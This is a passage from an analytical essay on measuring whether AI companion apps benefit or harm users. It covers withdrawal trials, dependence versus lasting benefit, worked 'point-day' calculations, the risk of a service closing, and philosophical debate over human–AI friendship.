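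To separate the effect of a chosen ending from selection, researchers could invite a random half of users to a programme that helps them say goodbye and plan their evenings, while leaving the decision to them. Suppose that 30% of the invited users leave, compared with 10% of the others, and that average loneliness is 0.04 SD lower in the invited group. Among people who left because of the invitation, the estimated reduction is

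0.04 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.2 SD

This assumes that the programme does nothing for people who keep their companion. The result would also say little about forced endings.

### When people improve after removal

People may feel better after giving up an AI companion even if it wasn't bad for them. They may be pleased with the money researchers paid them, proud of having kept a promise, or refreshed by a change of routine. Many parents enjoy a weekend without their children, but that doesn't mean they would be happier without them permanently.

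Payment is the easier problem to solve. Researchers could pay the control group the same amount to give up something else that takes up their evenings, such as a streaming service. If both groups improved equally, the improvement would probably have little to do with companions.

Ruling out novelty as the cause of an improvement takes longer. Pleasure in an unfamiliar free evening should fade over several months, while a gain from renewed friendships should last or grow. Novelty can also inflate the benefits of a companion that someone has just started using, so an improvement after the first two weeks with a companion calls for as much caution as an improvement after two weeks without one.

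### Matching the test to the claim

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, quote two testimonials from Replika's website. One user says her mood and relationships improved and that she "changed for the better." Another says his companion "fills in some too quiet corners" of a solitary life in the city. Their claims need different tests because the first user claims a lasting change in herself, while the second claims only to have company.

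| Claim about a companion | What has to be true | Invented cases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| It builds social confidence | L is above N | Lasting benefit |
| It provides company | K is above N | Lasting benefit, maintained benefit, dependence |
| People can stop without lasting harm | L is not below N | Lasting benefit, maintained benefit, displacement |
| Current users are better off keeping it | K is above L | Lasting benefit, maintained benefit, dependence |

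A product meant to build social confidence needs a positive legacy effect, measured by how confident users are with other people. If the confidence disappears along with the app, the user has not learned what the company promised to teach. Embodied made this kind of promise about Moxie.

A product meant to provide company needs to have a positive total effect only while people are using it. The benefit doesn't have to last after they stop, just as people don't expect a radio to keep them company after it breaks.

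However, a companion that causes dependence passes this test as easily as one that provides a maintained benefit. A company could truthfully advertise that its companion relieves loneliness even if it left people worse off than if they had never started. Researchers should therefore test whether people can stop without lasting harm, regardless of what the company advertises, just as doctors want to know whether patients can safely stop a drug as well as whether it works.

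No withdrawal study can settle whether a person can be friends with an AI companion, because the two sides could accept the same loneliness scores and still disagree. Replika calls its product "the AI companion who cares". Lott and Hasselberger argue that a person cannot be friends with such software, because a friend cares about the other's good for its own sake and software has no good of its own. Munn and Weijers (2025) take the opposite view in *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*. They argue that friendship does not require feelings and that programmers could give an AI good intentions.

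The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the loneliness scores themselves. In Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, he says that a companion might make someone feel less lonely for a moment but "doesn't change the fact that they're still alone". Researchers could partly address this by also counting how often participants see other people.

Sparrow also warns that every interaction an older person has with a robot is one less opportunity to interact with a human. A trial that gave companions to half the residents of a care home could miss this harm. If the managers responded by cutting staff, every resident would get fewer visits, including those in the control group. To detect the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign whole care homes to receive companions or not.

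### Weighing the good days against the bad

One way to weigh a benefit during use against distress afterwards is to count point-days, where one point-day is a difference of one point in wellbeing for one day. In the invented example, a user with a maintained benefit is 10 points better off than a never-user on each day with the companion. After she loses it, the fading reaction of 12 × e^(−t/10) points adds up to

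12 × 10 = 120 point-days

She gains 10 point-days for each day of use, so 12 days of use offset the acute loss. After a year she has gained 3,650 point-days, far more than she would lose in even a miserable month.

Dependence changes the result because the loss doesn't end with the acute reaction. Suppose that a user gains the same 10 points a day for 100 days, or 1,000 point-days. The acute reaction leaves 880 of these. If she then remains 6 points below where she would have been without the companion, the rest of the gain lasts for

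880 / 6 ≈ 147 days

About 147 days after the companion is removed, her losses cancel out the gain from 100 days of use. After that, she is worse off overall than if she had never started.

The age at which someone loses a companion therefore matters. A woman who uses one from the age of 75 to 85 gains 36,500 point-days, and a six-point deficit would take more than 16 years to cancel them, which may be longer than she lives. A boy who uses one for a year and loses it at 16 would have a net loss after about 19 months, with most of his life ahead of him. The legacy effect is thus a much stronger argument against giving companions to teenagers than to people in their eighties.

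These figures assume that the deficit never shrinks. If it halves about every six weeks, as in the faster version of the economists' model, it adds up to about 365 point-days. The user with 100 days of use would then end up 515 point-days ahead. If the deficit shrank at a tenth of that speed, her losses would cancel her gain after about 168 days. Whether a dependent user comes out ahead can therefore depend on the speed of recovery, which no study of companion users has measured.

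A badly handled ending can still harm a user whose total is positive. Suppose proper notice and a chance to say goodbye would have halved the acute loss. Knox and colleagues' definition of harm also compares a companion with a better-designed one, so the avoidable 60 point-days count as harm, even if the user's total is positive by thousands of point-days. But Knox and colleagues do not count a failure to benefit someone as harm, so a benefit ending with the product would not be enough to count as harm.

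### Whether an insecure benefit is worth less

A benefit that requires continued use of a companion can last only as long as the company keeps providing it. According to Hausfeld's *Rights against erasure*, which introduces a paper by Giulia Trojano, users have no right of recourse if a company deletes or alters their companion.

If a service closes after two years, a user with a maintained benefit has gained 7,300 point-days and loses 120 of them, less than 2%, to the acute reaction. A dependent user loses the same 120, and then the lasting deficit cancels the rest of her gain in a little over three years. On these numbers, the risk of closure is a serious defect only if the product creates dependence.

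Worrying about a closure could do more harm than the closure itself. *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (Herington, 2019) distinguishes the actual chance of keeping something good, a person's beliefs about that chance, and the feeling of being safe. In the paper's example, Ava learns at 30 that she has a heart defect with a 30% chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but a laboratory mix-up leads her to believe she is healthy. Carol is healthy. All three live outwardly identical lives until they die in a car accident at 40.

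Herington argues that only Ava's life was worse, because she was afraid and could not make long-term plans. The defect did not affect Bao, because she never knew about it and it never harmed her. By the same reasoning, a companion user loses nothing from a risk of closure if she doesn't suspect it and the closure never happens. If she knows about the risk, and worry lowers her wellbeing by one point a day for two years, she loses about 730 point-days, six times as much as from the acute reaction.

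K already reflects this worry when researchers measure it among ordinary users. A trial that guaranteed participants their companion for a year would remove the worry, so it might find a larger benefit than people get from a commercial app.

Herington judges lives after they have ended, when it is clear which risks came true. A person deciding whether to start using a companion doesn't have that information, so the risk should count in her decision. Not knowing about the risk can also lead her to plan badly. If she expects her companion to be there for life, she might turn down a job near her sister because she doesn't feel she needs her sister's company. This is a good reason for companies to explain the risks clearly and give reasonable warning of a closure, as Munn and Weijers ask, even though some users will worry more.

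Wolff and de-Shalit give security more weight. In their book *Disadvantage*, they treat risk and insecurity as a central part of being badly off. On their view, a man whose only company is an app that may close next month could be disadvantaged even while he feels content.

Philip Pettit, whose theory Herington discusses, thinks love requires care that would survive changes in the other person's disposition. An AI companion whose warmth could disappear with the provider's next update would not meet this requirement, even if the update never came. Herington accepts that some goods may need to be robust in this way but denies that this makes security valuable in general.

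Herington also leaves out risks that other people impose, because imposing a risk on someone may wrong them without harming them. Users could therefore have a legitimate complaint against a company that keeps the power to delete their companions without notice, even if it never does.

The comfort a companion has already given still counts if the companion might be withdrawn, just as the good insulin did last year still counts if a shortage threatens. The risk of withdrawal makes the companion less valuable to rely on, and the natural response is to make access more secure. That could mean requiring companies to give long notice or let users move their companion elsewhere. If the companion creates dependence, however, more secure access only postpones the harm and may give it longer to grow.

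### What the sums leave out

A fall from 60 to 32 for one day counts the same in point-days as a fall of one point for 28 days, though the first could put someone in danger and the second might go unnoticed. Averaging across users also lets many people's pleasant evenings offset the harm to someone who becomes suicidal after a shutdown, even though those evenings don't help that person. The sums also leave out effects on anyone but the user, such as a brother who hears from her less often.

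They also omit the user's own view of the relationship. John Tattersal, whose testimonial opens the paper by Lott and Hasselberger, says most of his blood relatives have died and his friends have moved on. He writes, "I love my Replika like she was human". If he lost his companion and settled six points lower than if he had never had it, he might still say he would choose those years again, as many widows would say of their marriages.

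How much his opinion should count depends partly on what wellbeing is. For a hedonist, only the quality of a person's experiences matters, and point-days come close to measuring that if the questionnaire is good. According to other theories Herington discusses, a life also goes better when people get what they want, or when it contains goods such as friendship and achievement. If one of these theories is right, a person could have reason to value a relationship that lowered their total score.

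Users' opinions need some scrutiny too. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) points out that a user's preferences and perceptions change through the relationship itself, so a companion may help to shape the user's opinion that it was worth having. Spouses also shape each other's opinions of their marriage, and people don't usually dismiss those opinions for that reason. Unlike a spouse, though, the company that sells a companion can earn subscription fees from the user's good opinion of it.

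Researchers could ask users whether they would choose the relationship again, first while they have the companion and then a year after they lose it. By then, a former user is no longer paying for the companion and knows what life is like without it. If she still says yes, her answer deserves weight even if her legacy effect is −6.
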